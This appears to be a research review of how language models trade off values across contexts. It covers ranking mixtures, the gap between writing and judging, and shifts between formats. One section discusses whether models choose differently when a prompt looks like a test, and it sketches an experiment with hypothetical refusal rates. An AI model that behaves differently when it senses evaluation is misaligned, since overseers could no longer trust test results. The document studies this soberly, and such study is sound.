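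The number of rankings varied widely, and a single ranking was enough in nine of the 28 combinations of model and task. For the moral dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B used a single ranking that gave priority to protecting children and pregnant women. This ranking resembled the largest component in human choices, which had 59% of the weight. A second human component, with 26%, gave priority to protecting doctors and executives instead.

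A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. When ranking cities by population, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 3rd in two components and 41st in its main one, which is inconsistency about a fact rather than a difference in values. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that correlated noise between items could look like a mixture, and that they have no independent evidence for the components. In simulations, their method recovered up to four components well but did worse with five, so the two estimates close to five are especially doubtful.

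A mixture of different trade-offs could explain the effect of deployment context. A model could use the same sets of trade-offs in news articles and Reddit posts but in different proportions. A researcher who fitted one set of weights to each context would then find a shift, just as they would if the mix of raters changed. Trhlik and colleagues fitted a single set of utilities to each context, so their results cannot distinguish a change in the proportions from a change in the trade-offs themselves.

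### Writing an answer and judging one

A model can also follow different priorities when it writes and when it judges. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Factor Level Preferences to Improve Human-Model Alignment*, compared the two with a method called PROFILE. For writing, they asked each model for five responses to the same prompt, one to deserve each score from 1 to 5. For judging, they asked the model to pick the better of two existing responses. For each factor, such as length or fluency, they calculated

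factor score = (C − D) / (C + D + T),

where C is the number of pairs in which the preferred response has more of the factor, D the number in which it has less, and T the number of ties. A score near 1 means that the preferred response nearly always has more of that factor.

When GPT-4o wrote summaries, length had a score of 0.978, which means the summaries meant to score higher were almost always longer. In people's choices, the top factors were whether the summary kept the original's intent (0.596) and its level of formality (0.594). The researchers ranked the factors by score and compared each model's ranking with the human one. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.156 when it wrote summaries and 0.822 when it judged them. It criticised its own summaries for unnecessary details, although its high-scoring summaries contained more facts.

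These scores do not measure how much of one attribute a model would give up for another. Longer summaries usually contain more facts, so length and number of facts can both score highly even if only one matters. The two settings also used different responses. Asking for a deliberately poor summary is artificial, and shortening the text may be an easy way to produce one. Oh and colleagues partly addressed this by showing that the responses written to score 5 were the most similar to the models' ordinary answers.

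They also compared some models with the reward models used to train them. On summaries, the reward models' factor rankings were closer to the human ranking than the trained models' were, both when the trained models wrote summaries and when they judged them. The reward models were therefore probably not the main source of the mismatch with the human ranking, which fits the evidence that training can change how much influence each attribute has.

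The models in that study are now old, but later work also found a link between what models write and what they choose. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility, as fitted to their forced choices, more than 60% of the time. Forced choices therefore predict free answers well above chance, but many free answers differ from the prediction.

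Blumer and colleagues found that how a model generates options can affect its later choices. When Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 200 fictional cities, it wrote them in themed groups, such as names based on the seasons. In later comparisons, it favoured names from themes such as mythology over names based on medieval trades or chess. If a developer uses one model both to propose answers and to choose among them, the model's preferences may partly depend on how it grouped the answers while writing them.

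To test whether context affects longer writing, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write texts on 100 topics in the same five contexts, then scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The order of the models changed with the context on every trait, but the scores hardly moved, with a median difference of 0.3 percentage points. Context can therefore clearly affect forced choices between lives or countries while having very little effect on the tone of ordinary text.

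### When a prompt looks like a test

Developers measure trade-offs in evaluations, so it matters whether a model chooses differently when a prompt looks like a test. None of these five studies directly varied how much a prompt looked like one. Trhlik and colleagues' neutral context, a bare choice between two outcomes, looks more like a test than a request for a vlog script does. That could explain some of the difference in results between the two prompts, but they also differ in tone, audience and point of view.

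Trhlik and colleagues also cite an April 2026 system card in which Anthropic describes a model's testing and reports that the model's preferences changed substantially depending on who asked and how. They note that this evidence covers only one family of models and a narrow scenario about the models' welfare. Changing who asks also differs from giving the model a sign that it is being tested.

A direct experiment would give a model the same requests with and without such signs, and measure how often it refuses dangerous and harmless ones. Suppose the signs raise refusals of dangerous requests from 80% to 95% and refusals of harmless ones from 10% to 30%. The model has become more cautious and less helpful, as it would if harmlessness had gained weight. If refusals of harmless requests instead stay at 10%, the model is distinguishing the two kinds of request better, and its trade-off may not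 have changed. An evaluation that counted only refusals of dangerous requests would give the same result in both cases.

The comparison would also need a noise floor, which researchers could measure by adding other sentences of similar length and tone.

### Are the shifts a sensible response to the task?

A good writer would write a news article and a Reddit post differently because they have different readers. A user who asks for a vlog script may also want a more personal or provocative choice than a newspaper would print. A model's choices may therefore differ across formats because it infers what the user wants in each. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish such inferences from changes in the model's own preferences. They argue that in either case, a safety result from one context gives limited assurance about another.

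The adaptation reading is most plausible for questions of taste, such as which country has cooler people. The average gap between the rankings of Global North and Global South countries moved by 1.9 places across contexts on the four subjective traits, but by only 0.4 on the two more objective ones.

Differences between contexts are harder to justify for facts. A country's life expectancy is the same in a school essay and a Reddit post, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's choices about it differed significantly between six of the ten pairs of contexts. These differences may be small, even though they are statistically significant, and some countries have similar life expectancies, but a user gains nothing from getting a different answer when the context changes.

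Choices about lives are harder to classify. The format of a text is no reason to change how much a death in one region counts relative to a death in another. But the model was choosing what to write, and a scriptwriter can create a character whose views the scriptwriter rejects. To test whether the model's values change or only its writing, researchers could keep the formats and ask the model to allocate a medical budget, so that its choice has consequences beyond the text. If the exchange rates still differed between a Reddit post and a news article, suitability for the reader would be a poor explanation.

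Researchers could also ask people to make the same choices while writing in the same five formats. If people's exchange rates shifted in the same directions by similar amounts, the models' shifts might come from ordinary writing conventions they had learned. That would not make the shifts acceptable in a system that decides whose life to save.
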